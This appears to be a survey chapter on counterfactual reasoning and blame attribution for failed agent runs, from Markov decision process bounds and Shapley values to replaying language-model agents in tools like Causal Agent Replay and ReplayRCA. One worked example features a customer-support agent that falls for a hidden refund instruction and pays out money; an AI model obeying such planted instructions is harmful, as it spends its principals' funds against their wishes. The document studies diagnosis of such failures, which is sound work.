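A doctor reviewing a case may find it more useful to know which few decisions to change than what an entirely new policy would have done. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore look for the best alternative that differs from the observed run in at most k actions.

They first build a counterfactual Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the original, but its transition probabilities at each step depend on what happened at that step of the observed run. If the agent repeats the observed action in the observed state, it reaches the observed next state with certainty. Otherwise, the Gumbel-max model gives the probabilities.

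The search works backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still available. With b as the observed action at the current step and P̃ as the counterfactual transition probability, h(s, r, c) is the larger of two values:

- **Keep the action:** R(s, b) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, b) × h(s′, r − 1, c)
- **Change it:** the maximum, over all other actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) × h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

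The sums run over the possible next states s′. When c reaches 0, the agent has to keep the observed actions. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of changes, because the best later change may depend on which state an earlier one leads to.

The search finds the best answer for the assumed model. In a corridor run where the clumsy policy went sideways and fell in, changing the second action alone raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.89, and further changes don't help. In the unlucky run of the trained policy, no change helps under the Gumbel-max model, but under another compatible model, changing the second action would certainly have saved the agent. If the assumed model is wrong, an "optimal" explanation can be useless or miss a simple change that would have prevented the failure.

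### Bounding the answer over all compatible models

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest answers across all compatible models, instead of picking one.

Each value of the noise can be treated as a complete table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model then assigns a probability to each table, and the probabilities of all tables containing a given transition must add up to that transition's known probability. In principle, an analyst could search over all such assignments for the one that makes the counterfactual probability lowest or highest. But even a 4-by-4 grid with four actions has 16⁶⁴ tables, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for this search to be practical.

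Lally and colleagues prove that the search is unnecessary, because the limits depend only on the transition probabilities for the observed state and action and for the alternative state and action. Without further assumptions, these limits are the ones used above for the corridor.

These limits can be wide, and the uncertainty compounds over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add stability and a new assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

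- The state that did follow can't be less likely under the alternative than its ordinary probability there.
- A state that could have followed but didn't can't be more likely under the alternative than its ordinary probability there.

With both assumptions, the limits still have closed formulas. For example, for the state that actually followed, the upper limit is still min(P, q)/P, but the lower limit is now at least q. In the corridor run where the agent went forward and got past, the range for the chance that sideways would have worked narrows from 0 to 0.11 down to 0.10 to 0.11.

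A small example shows what effect the assumptions can have. From state 0, an agent moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. On one step, the agent was in state 0 and moved to state 1. Where would it have gone if it had been in state 1 on that step instead?

| Method | Chance of state 0 | Chance of state 2 |
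|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max model | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Any compatible model | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability only | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the Gumbel-max model, the outcome was state 1 rather than state 0 or 2, so neither of those states is likely to have had a very large random bonus. With less randomness, the more probable state is chosen more often, and the chance of state 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this increase unreasonable, since the agent could have reached state 2 and did not. Monotonicity caps the chances of states 0 and 2 at 0.4 and 0.6, and since the two chances must add up to 1, both must equal their caps.

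### How well the cautious policies do

With limits for every transition, an analyst can look for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst compatible model. If the assumptions and transition probabilities are right, the policy's actual expected reward is at least that high.

Lally and colleagues tested this in four environments. In the grid, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid a hazard, and its moves go in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in another. In Frozen Lake, it has to avoid holes in the ice, and in Aircraft it has to avoid another plane. The fourth environment is a sepsis simulator. The table gives the average worst-case reward over 100 observed runs:

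| Environment | Cautious policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, 0.4 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The cautious policy will always do at least as well in this comparison, because it maximises the worst-case reward. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it is large in sepsis and small in the more predictable grid.

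Caution can also lead to worse results. The cautious policy often repeats the observed actions, because the limits are narrowest for those actions, and it departs from them only when an improvement is guaranteed. After one catastrophic sepsis run, the Gumbel-max policy did better than the cautious one on average across a sample of compatible models, although neither reliably improved on what had happened.

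Lally and colleagues also used runs from a poor policy in the 0.4 grid to predict the average return of a better one. Their limits, averaged over the runs, contained the true value, and the Gumbel-max estimate came close to it. This is a useful check on the calculations, but it can't show which model gives the right answer for an individual run, because every compatible model gives the correct average, as Buesing and colleagues proved.

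### Is monotonicity justified?

Lally and colleagues' argument for monotonicity sounds sensible but can fail in their own grid. They argue that observations carry information, so if an outcome was possible and did not occur, we should treat it as relatively less likely in counterfactual scenarios too.

Suppose the environment first determines whether the agent slips, regardless of the direction it chose, and a slip sends it in one of the other three directions. The agent chose right and moved right, so it did not slip. If it had chosen up, it would certainly have moved up. But monotonicity limits the chance of moving up to its ordinary value, 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in the other, because a slip could have taken the agent up and did not. Monotonicity therefore excludes one of the most natural models of slipping, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

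The experiments don't show much need for the assumptions either. Removing both widened the average range only from 0.08 to 0.10 in the 0.9 grid, from 0.55 to 0.65 in the 0.4 grid, and from 0.138 to 0.140 in sepsis. Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are not overly restrictive. However, a small average change doesn't show that the true model is still within the range. The averages also omit transitions with an upper limit of zero, so they may leave out some that stability has ruled out.

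Without the assumptions, the cautious policies did slightly worse in most environments but still had a better worst case than the Gumbel-max policies. Assuming monotonicity as a general rule therefore looks convenient but not fully justified. Lally and colleagues also provide formulas that don't assume it, so an analyst can report the wider range by default and narrow it only if someone who knows the environment can defend the assumption.

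### The fewest changes that work in every model

All of these methods treat the transition probabilities as known, but analysts usually estimate them from data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, by the same three researchers, replaces each probability with a confidence interval. If these intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting counterfactual limits are valid with at least 90% confidence, assuming stability and monotonicity.

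In the 0.9 grid, the researchers used runs of a poor policy to bound the expected reward of the best one, whose true value is 333. The number of simulated runs used to estimate the transition probabilities affected the average limits as follows:

| Runs used for estimation | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
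| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

Even if the probabilities were known exactly, the width would still be 138. So after a million runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the causal model, and more data of the same kind can't remove that uncertainty.

The researchers then looked for the fewest action changes that would raise the expected reward to a chosen target in every compatible model. As in the search by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the program tracks how many changes remain, but it uses the worst transition probabilities at each step. A solution guarantees only the average reward over the possible continuations of the run, so some of them may still fall short of the target.

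With 100,000 runs of data, the resulting policies did nearly as well in the worst case as policies based on the exact probabilities. Both scored 283 in the 0.9 grid, while in Aircraft the policies based on data scored −25 and those based on exact probabilities scored −11. Gumbel-max policies based on the same amount of data scored 227 in the grid and −78 in Aircraft. The Gumbel-max method also often suggested fewer changes than were necessary across all compatible models, especially in these two environments.

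In one grid run, the agent walked into a fire. When the method was allowed to change one action, it changed the second, so that the agent moved back towards the start. Most of the counterfactual runs then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. When it was allowed two changes, it altered the action that had led into the fire, and over 60% of the runs reached the goal. The minimum number of changes therefore depends on what outcome counts as good enough. The two-change solution also doesn't just add a second change to the one-change solution, so the method doesn't rank individual actions by importance.

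The limits can be wider than necessary. The method bounds each transition separately, so the worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce. The guarantee still holds, but the method's solution may include more changes than the agent needed.

Hidden causes are a more serious problem because the method assumes that none affect both the actions and the outcomes. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis study, the original policy responded to glucose levels that were missing from the data. Collecting more of the same data would narrow the confidence intervals, but the estimated probabilities could still be wrong.

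### When the agent is unknown

In the gated-room experiment of Déletang and colleagues, an unknown agent picked a red reward. This raises a similar problem, but about the agent instead of its environment. Déletang and colleagues expect such cases when no realistic simulation exists, or when a company restricts access to its agent.

Starting from even odds between red and green, they put the probability that the agent prefers red at 0.996 after seeing its choice. In their simulations, an agent of that type picks red with probability 0.996, so the probability that it would also have picked red in the other room is

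0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

The missing 0.008 mostly reflects the limited number of simulated runs of the two reference agents.

Suppose red was on the left in the observed room and on the right in the other, and the analysts had also allowed a 10% chance that the agent always takes the reward on the left. The two colour preferences split the remaining 90% equally. Ignoring errors, the probability that the agent prefers red, given that it picked red, is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. Allowing that 10% chance would therefore have lowered the answer from 0.99 to 0.82.

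Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals can't be verified empirically and are meaningless without a suitable group of similar agents. An analyst can improve the initial probabilities by studying more agents from that group, but further experiments of the same kind can't test stability or monotonicity.

### When a fixed seed answers the question

In a simulator, the analyst can change an action and rerun the program with the same random seed. Whether this answers what would have happened depends on what the question is about.

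If the question is what this program would have produced, rerunning it gives the answer without assuming stability or monotonicity. This applies to an agent in a video game, where the program is the agent's whole environment.

If the simulator stands in for a hospital or a road, the seed can hide a modelling choice. In the example with four next states, the order in which the programmer listed the states determined whether the rerun led to state 3 or state 4. Programs using either order match the real transition probabilities equally well, so the fact that a program gives the same answer every time does not make its answer certain for the real world. Nobody may have noticed that the order of the list was a causal assumption.

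Reusing the seed can give a misleading comparison even within the program if all events draw from one stream of random numbers. If the changed action makes the program draw one extra number, every later event receives a different number from before, so the rerun changes the random numbers as well as the action. A programmer can prevent this by giving each event its own random numbers, fixed by the step and the type of event.

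Rerunning is more informative about the real world when the random numbers represent specific physical causes, such as the wind or the location of a prize. People can examine the claim that the wind would have been the same whichever way the agent turned. If someone recorded the wind during the original run, the analyst can use the measured value instead of inferring it. In the two-door example, recording the prize's location would be enough to answer the question.

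## Dividing responsibility among decisions and agents

Responsibility for a failed run can be hard to divide, even if an analyst knows exactly how the run would have gone after any change, because the effect of one decision may depend on others.

Suppose a delivery robot loads the wrong parcel and then skips a label check that would have caught the mistake. Correcting either error would have saved the delivery. In another run, the robot loads the wrong parcel and drives to the wrong address, so correcting only one error would not have saved the delivery. Assume that correcting one error doesn't change the robot's other choices and that a successful delivery has a value of 1.

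| Errors corrected | Wrong parcel, skipped check | Wrong parcel, wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| The first only | 1 | 0 |
| The second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Correcting all the errors gains 1 in both runs. But the gains from correcting each error alone add up to 2 in the first run, where each error looks fully responsible, and to 0 in the second, where each looks harmless. Rankings that replace one action at a time have the same limitation, as in the earlier example with two keys.

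### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total gain by correcting the errors one after another. Each error's share is the gain from correcting it, averaged over all possible orders. If v(S) is the outcome after correcting the errors in set S, the share of error i among n errors is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of errors in S.

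Two errors can be corrected in two orders. In the run with the skipped check, whichever correction comes first gains 1 and the other gains nothing. In the run with the wrong address, the first correction gains nothing and the second gains 1. Averaged over the two orders, each error gets ½ in both runs.

The shares now add up to the total, but they no longer show whether a run needed one correction or two. Someone trying to prevent the next failure should also look at the values of v.

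In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents that use software tools. In their example, an agent selects the wrong item and later ignores a visible sign of the mismatch. They assign half of the penalty to each decision, but call the equal split a neutral convention because one run isn't enough to determine each decision's causal contribution.

Shares can differ when there are more errors. Suppose the robot loads the wrong parcel, skips the check and drives to the wrong address. It succeeds only if the analyst corrects the address and at least one other error. If the analyst adds the corrections one at a time, correcting the address produces success in four of the six possible orders, and each of the other corrections does so in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the address and 1/6 each for the parcel and the check, although no single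 correction would have been enough.

With 20 steps there are over a million sets to test, so analysts usually sample orderings of the steps, as Shah does for language-model agents.

### What the mathematics settles

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply such methods to teams whose average return falls short of the best possible. They restate a theorem that the Shapley value is the only method with these three properties:

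- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total loss.
- **Symmetry:** agents who contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group of other agents, and never falls when those additions grow.

Accepting the theorem's conditions is a choice about fairness. Symmetry, for example, requires equal shares of responsibility for equal contributions, regardless of what each agent knew or had a duty to do. An employer might blame a skipped safety check more than an honest loading mistake, even if the two contributed equally to the failure.

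Other reasonable conditions lead to other methods. The Banzhaf index uses the same formula but gives every set S equal weight. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce, divides the gain from correcting each set equally among the members that can make a difference, then averages over the sets. For the robot's three errors, the methods give:

| Method | Parcel | Check | Address | Total |
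|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Average participation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there is loss, and average participation assigns less.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also want blame to encourage good performance, so they require that an agent not receive more blame for switching to a policy that performs at least as well while the other agents' policies stay the same. They prove that no method can combine this condition with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that contribute nothing to the loss.

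For example, suppose two robots have to lift a table together, and neither lifts. By symmetry, each gets half of the blame. If the first robot lifts and the second still doesn't, nothing the first robot could change would help, so its blame should be zero. But the table stays on the floor in both cases, so the condition on performance requires the first robot's blame to stay at half.

Here it seems better to drop the condition on performance, since the first robot did its part. The conflict matters more if agents respond to blame, as in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where agents weigh reward against the responsibility they may incur. In a gridworld where one agent could override another, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that acting optimally did not minimize the overriding agent's Shapley blame. Under average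 participation, acting optimally did minimize its blame there, but in general that method meets only a weaker version of the condition on performance.

The analyst also has to choose what to divide the blame among. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that some researchers apply the Shapley value to whole agents and others to steps. If the analyst treats the loading mistake and the skipped check as one error, the address's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the run is the same.

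### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The theory of actual causation instead concerns which events caused a particular outcome. Its simplest test is the but-for test used in law. A set of actions is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without them and no smaller part of the set passes the same test. Each error is a cause by itself in the run with the skipped check, while only the pair is a cause in the run with the wrong address.

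The but-for test can fail when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore let the analyst hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The suspected cause counts as an actual cause if the outcome then changes and changing only part of the suspected cause would not be enough to change it. This is the latest of several versions of their definition.

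Hana Chockler, a co-author of the decision rankings described earlier, and Halpern turned such causes into a score. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives it as

responsibility = 1 / (1 + |Γ|)

where Γ is the smallest set of additional changes needed before changing the suspected cause alters the outcome. Each error scores 1 in the run with the skipped check and ½ in the run with the wrong address. Unlike the Shapley value, this score distinguishes the two runs. But the scores add up to 2 in the first run, and *AUDITA* (2026), which uses them to audit systems of several agents, stresses that they are not shares of the outcome.

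The score also does not depend on how many causes a decision belongs to. When all three errors occur, the address error belongs to two causes, one with the parcel error and one with the check error, yet all three errors score ½.

Finding actual causes is generally slow because the number of combinations to check grows quickly. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) speeds up the search by using simplified models, and identifies causes of safety violations in simulations of systems including a moon lander and an F-16 autopilot.

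### Causes of a policy's choice

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and colleagues, 2022) uses actual causation to explain why a policy chose an action, not why a run ended as it did. The possible causes are state features, rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states.

They use an older version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which also allows other variables to take values they didn't actually have. A feature is a cause of the action if changing it, alone or together with other features, changes the action, and changing any of those other features without it does not.

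To score a feature, the algorithm first finds β, the smallest number of other features that must also change for the action to change. It then calculates the share of the feature's possible values that change the action, averages that share over the settings of the other features, and divides by 1 + β. If three of a feature's four values would change the action with no other changes, the feature scores 0.75.

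In one example, a robot that will break down in two steps turns left instead of heading straight for a goal it can't reach in time. The time to failure scores 0.85, the robot's location 0.68 and the type of square 0.60. In a variant where each repair earns a small reward, the reward at one goal stops being a cause of the robot's choice because the robot repeatedly collects repair rewards instead of going there, which shows that the rewards are badly designed.

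The results depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. Nashed and colleagues limit rewards to between −100 and 100, so a reward that would affect the choice only at values outside that range doesn't count as a cause. In a study of 189 people, participants preferred these explanations to older kinds that used the same type of information, but the study didn't measure understanding.

### When agents react to each other

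*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that these definitions can identify the wrong causes when one agent's action depends on another's.

In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death because the victim lives if we hold the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

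The but-for test gives a sensible answer here, but not in another example. An assassin has two chances to poison a drink and uses the first. If it had not, it would have used the second. To save the victim, we have to change both choices, so the but-for cause includes the assassin's decision not to add poison the second time.

The revised definition starts with a but-for cause and divides its actions into two groups. An action belongs to the actual cause if the agent would have had the same information at that decision in the changed run as in the actual run. The remaining actions are only conditions the analyst has to set. In the drink example, the cause is the first poisoning, because at the second chance the assassin would have found the drink unpoisoned. In the bodyguard example, the cause is the poisoning of the wine.

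Chockler and Halpern's score gives the assassin with two chances a responsibility of ½, because saving the victim takes two changes. An assassin with no backup plan would score 1. A revised score doesn't include an agent's own conditions in the size of the cause, so both assassins score 1. This is an improvement, since planning a second attempt should not reduce anyone's responsibility.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions in a card game between two teams of two. In at least half of the games in which the team under study took 12 actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more actions that the paper's condition on information rules out. The definitions therefore often disagree, but the comparison doesn't show which is right.

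Even with an agreed definition, the responsibility score depends on how the analyst weights the causes. In one drawn game, the search found 19 combinations of causes and conditions. As the weights reflected more of this detail, most of the responsibility shifted from one player to a teammate.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also affect the outcome by changing what other agents do later. Suppose an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because the treatment was better, or because the clinician would have overridden it.

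Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these possibilities by comparing three versions of a run, all with the same noise:

1. Change the AI's recommendation and record what both agents do afterwards.
2. Take the original run.
3. Keep the original recommendation, but make the clinician take the later actions from version 1 and the AI take those from version 2.

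The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. If the clinician never overrides the AI, this effect is zero.

Like other counterfactuals, this effect cannot be identified without a further assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a fixed order of outcomes, as in the earlier example with four next states, instead of the Gumbel-max model. In a game with a known causal model, some wrong orders caused substantial errors, though the sepsis results below were similar under five other orders.

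In simulated sepsis treatment, researchers looked for alternative actions in failed runs that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The clinician's changed response would therefore often have been enough to save the patient. The new treatment might also have been enough even if the clinician's response had not changed.

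### Splitting one action's effect

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's total effect into one part that passes through later actions and another that passes through the environment.

In one failed sepsis run, a different treatment at step 10 would have raised the chance of success from 0 to 0.82. If the patient had received the original treatment but both agents had then acted as they would have after the new one, the chance would have been about 0.374. The total effect therefore splits as follows:

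0.82 = (0.374 − 0) + (0.82 − 0.374) = 0.374 + 0.446

The first part passes through the agents and the second through the patient's condition.

This sum is always exact because it adds and subtracts the same middle value. But the analyst could instead change the treatment first, keep the later actions fixed, and then let the agents respond. That order can give a different split because the two parts interact. The published formula uses one order, whereas the Shapley value would average the results of both.

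Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the total effect between the clinician and the AI. They tested 8,728 alternative actions, each with a total effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the agents' part by up to 95%. The Shapley values always added up to the agents' part, as the formula guarantees.

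An agent can play a role in an outcome and still get a share of zero. In a delivery game, a language model directs two robots to their destinations. When the analysts made one robot pick up a different object, the language model sent it to a different destination. The language model's share was still zero, because the method assigns credit to the robot that carried out the new instruction.

Each state's share of the environment's part of the effect depends on how much knowing the state's noise, and that of the actions taken there, would reduce uncertainty about that part. In the sepsis run, nearly all of this part went to the patient's state at step 13. But the shares measure how much each state contributes to the uncertainty, not its importance. In a fully predictable environment, the method can't divide this part.

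Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician should know how a treatment affects a patient, but may not be able to predict how an unfamiliar AI will respond. They therefore leave out the part that passes through the AI's later actions, so the clinician receives 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. The causal model and the chosen formulas determine the percentage, but excusing the clinician for the rest is a moral judgement. A hospital that had trained its staff to anticipate the AI's responses could reasonably disagree.

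## Replaying the failed runs of language-model agents

To divide responsibility for a failed run, an analyst has to know how the run would have gone after each correction. With a language-model agent, the analyst can often find out by replaying the run, which means restoring it to an earlier step, changing something there and letting the agent continue.

### A language model as a policy

A language-model agent fits the standard definition of a policy. Shah defines the state at each step as everything the model reads before it acts: its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The action is what the model writes next, such as a message or a call to a tool that issues refunds. The model samples the action from π(a | s), the tool returns a result, and both become part of the next state. After the run, a user-supplied function scores the outcome from 0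 to 1. For teams of agents, *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a schedule that determines which agent acts at each step.

Replaying such an agent is harder than replaying a game. Models that run on a company's shared servers can give different outputs for the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors vary with the number of requests the server processes together. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. A model run locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replayed exactly.

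An analyst also can't undo a real refund or email, so replays need simulated tools or tools that can be reset to an earlier state. Shah used only mock tools.

Two runs of a language-model agent also rarely reach the same state. In a maze, many runs pass through the same square, so an analyst can count how often each action there leads to success. An agent's long message history, however, usually occurs only once, and changing one word in it changes every later state. Xia and colleagues warn that changing one step often alters later prompts, tool results and the coordination between agents, which can make conclusions from a replay unstable. Analysts therefore compare how often whole runs succeed instead of matching them step by step.

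### Drawing a step again

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, offers five interventions at a chosen step:

- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the earlier messages, much as investigators edited the notes of Mythos 5
- switch to a different model from that step on

To find the step that caused a failure, Shah's program keeps all the actions before a given step, samples a new action at that step, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times. The step's effect is the drop in the failure rate from the recorded run's 100%, which equals the share of reruns that succeed.

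However, redrawing one step also redraws every later step, because the agent then responds to a new history. In the example of the customer-support agent that fell for a hidden refund instruction, suppose that looking up the order has no influence, the agent falls for the instruction in 40% of runs, and it always pays once it has decided to.

| Step redrawn | Failure rate afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
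| Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Issue the money | 100% | 0 |

The harmless look-up seems as important as the decision, because after it is redrawn the agent decides again. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this run that step is the decision, the last one where a redraw could still prevent the refund.

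This rule finds the last chance to save a run, which may come after the first mistake. If a robot loads the wrong parcel and then skips a label check that it usually makes, the rule picks the skipped check. The blame can also move to a later step just because the analyst did more reruns. If redrawing some late step saves the run 5% of the time, 20 reruns will usually give an interval that includes zero, while 200 will usually give one that excludes it.

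Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the rule picked it. In another, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The published figures imply that each went wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing the first step, and therefore also the second, lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing the second alone lowers it to 0.3. These reductions, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to 1.61, although redrawing every step lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. Shah's estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third.

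These tests show that the program calculates what it should, but not that it finds the right step in a real agent's run. The Shapley estimate also has a problem in real runs, because it sometimes redraws an early action while holding a later one fixed. The program might then make the agent refund an order it never looked up in that version of the run.

### Replacing a step with a better action

*CausalFlow* instead counts a step as responsible if any of three corrections written by a language model makes the run succeed. This shows whether a better action would have avoided the failure, whereas redrawing the step shows how often the same agent would avoid it if it decided again.

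Suppose an agent always consults an outdated refund policy. Redrawing that step never helps, so the step has no effect by Shah's measure, even though reading the current policy would have saved the run. If the agent makes this mistake only one time in ten, redrawing the step saves the run 90% of the time, and correcting it always does. Redrawing is good at finding occasional slips but can't find mistakes the agent makes every time.

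The correction test has its own weakness, because its result depends on who writes the corrections. A faulty step can seem not to have caused the failure if the model proposes three bad replacements, and a harmless step can seem to have caused it if a replacement contains the answer to the whole task. The prompt in *CausalFlow* included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful proposals fell by 21 percentage points on a difficult web-search benchmark and by 6 on a medical one. It barely changed for arithmetic and rose by 6 for programming.

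Overall, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%. The researchers confirmed the programming repairs by running the code, but relied on a language model to predict or grade the outcome on the other three benchmarks. They audited 30 repairs on each of the two web-browsing benchmarks. Of the repairs they could judge, 91% were correct on one benchmark and 86% on the other.

A bigger gap is that nobody measured how often the agent would have succeeded on a rerun with its original step unchanged. If it succeeds in 20% of such reruns, three attempts at a harmless step will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. About half of all harmless steps would then count as responsible for the failure.

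### A placebo for replays

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the missing control, which they call a placebo. They test how well language models diagnose the failures of other agents. The diagnosing model reads a complete failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the run to that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue alone, five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is

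success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The agents work in the back office of a simulated online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and email customers. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name, or a yearly limit on compensation. A program checks the shop's final state against the correct one, to the cent, so no model has to grade the result. The shop is deterministic. To restore a run, the researchers re-execute its recorded actions and verify that every result matches the original, so any randomness comes from the agent.

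Canale and Soulis included only repeatable failures. From 792 first attempts by small language models, they kept a failure if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and succeeded at most once in five replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failed runs, with an average of 66 steps.

Thirteen models diagnosed each run. The researchers told them that it had failed but not why. The models couldn't send instructions to the agent, because the researchers deleted or shortened any free text in the replacement action. The table shows the best and worst models, two from the middle, and a baseline that picks a step at random and changes nothing.

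| Diagnosis | Success after the replacement | Success after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | +51.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | +42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | 10.9% | +42.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 2.2% | +32.3 |
| Random step, nothing changed | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 |

The baseline scores about zero by design, since both of its columns replay the same action. Its success rate is more informative because it shows that, without a placebo, someone who picked steps at random and changed nothing would appear to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures.

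That rate may seem high for failures that are supposed to be repeatable. A likely reason is that many of the random steps came before the agent's mistake, so the agent had another chance to avoid it, just as the refund agent had another chance to decide when the look-up was redrawn. The diagnosing models mostly chose steps where the agent rarely recovered on its own.

The placebo also changes the order of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks fourth by success rate alone but ninth by causal repair, because it chose steps where the original action also led to success fairly often. Claude Opus 5.5 rises from twelfth to a tie for seventh.

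These ranks mean little, however, because none of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and they estimate that it would take about 84 failures to detect a 10-point difference reliably. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs a second time, it named the same step in only 74% of them. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting for lack of computing power. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 15 points higher, which would have placed it fourth.

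A model can score well without knowing the answer to the task. About half of the runs had some of their information in images. The two models that could not read images repaired these runs about as well as the others did on average, because the best repair was often just to make the agent open an attachment.

### One refund, thirteen diagnoses

One run shows how much the choice of action matters. A customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued several refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email.

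| Replacement | Chosen by | Success after the replacement | Success after the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 models | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

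Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund that was already correct, so its score for this run is −60. When the researchers repeated the original refund instead, the agent then wrote a new email and passed the check three times out of five.

Restarting at step 34 with the original action never worked, even though this also gave the agent a new chance to write the email. The agent probably made mistakes on some refunds that it had got right the first time. Restarting from an earlier step gives an agent more chances both to correct a mistake and to make new ones. With only five reruns per action, some of these differences could be random.

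### Why scores against labels mislead

Most benchmarks for diagnosing agents compare the model's answer with a label and don't replay the run. The label is the step that a person or a rule has marked as decisive, so a model can score well by learning where in a run the labels usually fall.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows this with failed runs of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In three sets of runs, always naming the last step as the one at fault was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the tested methods that read the runs did as well.

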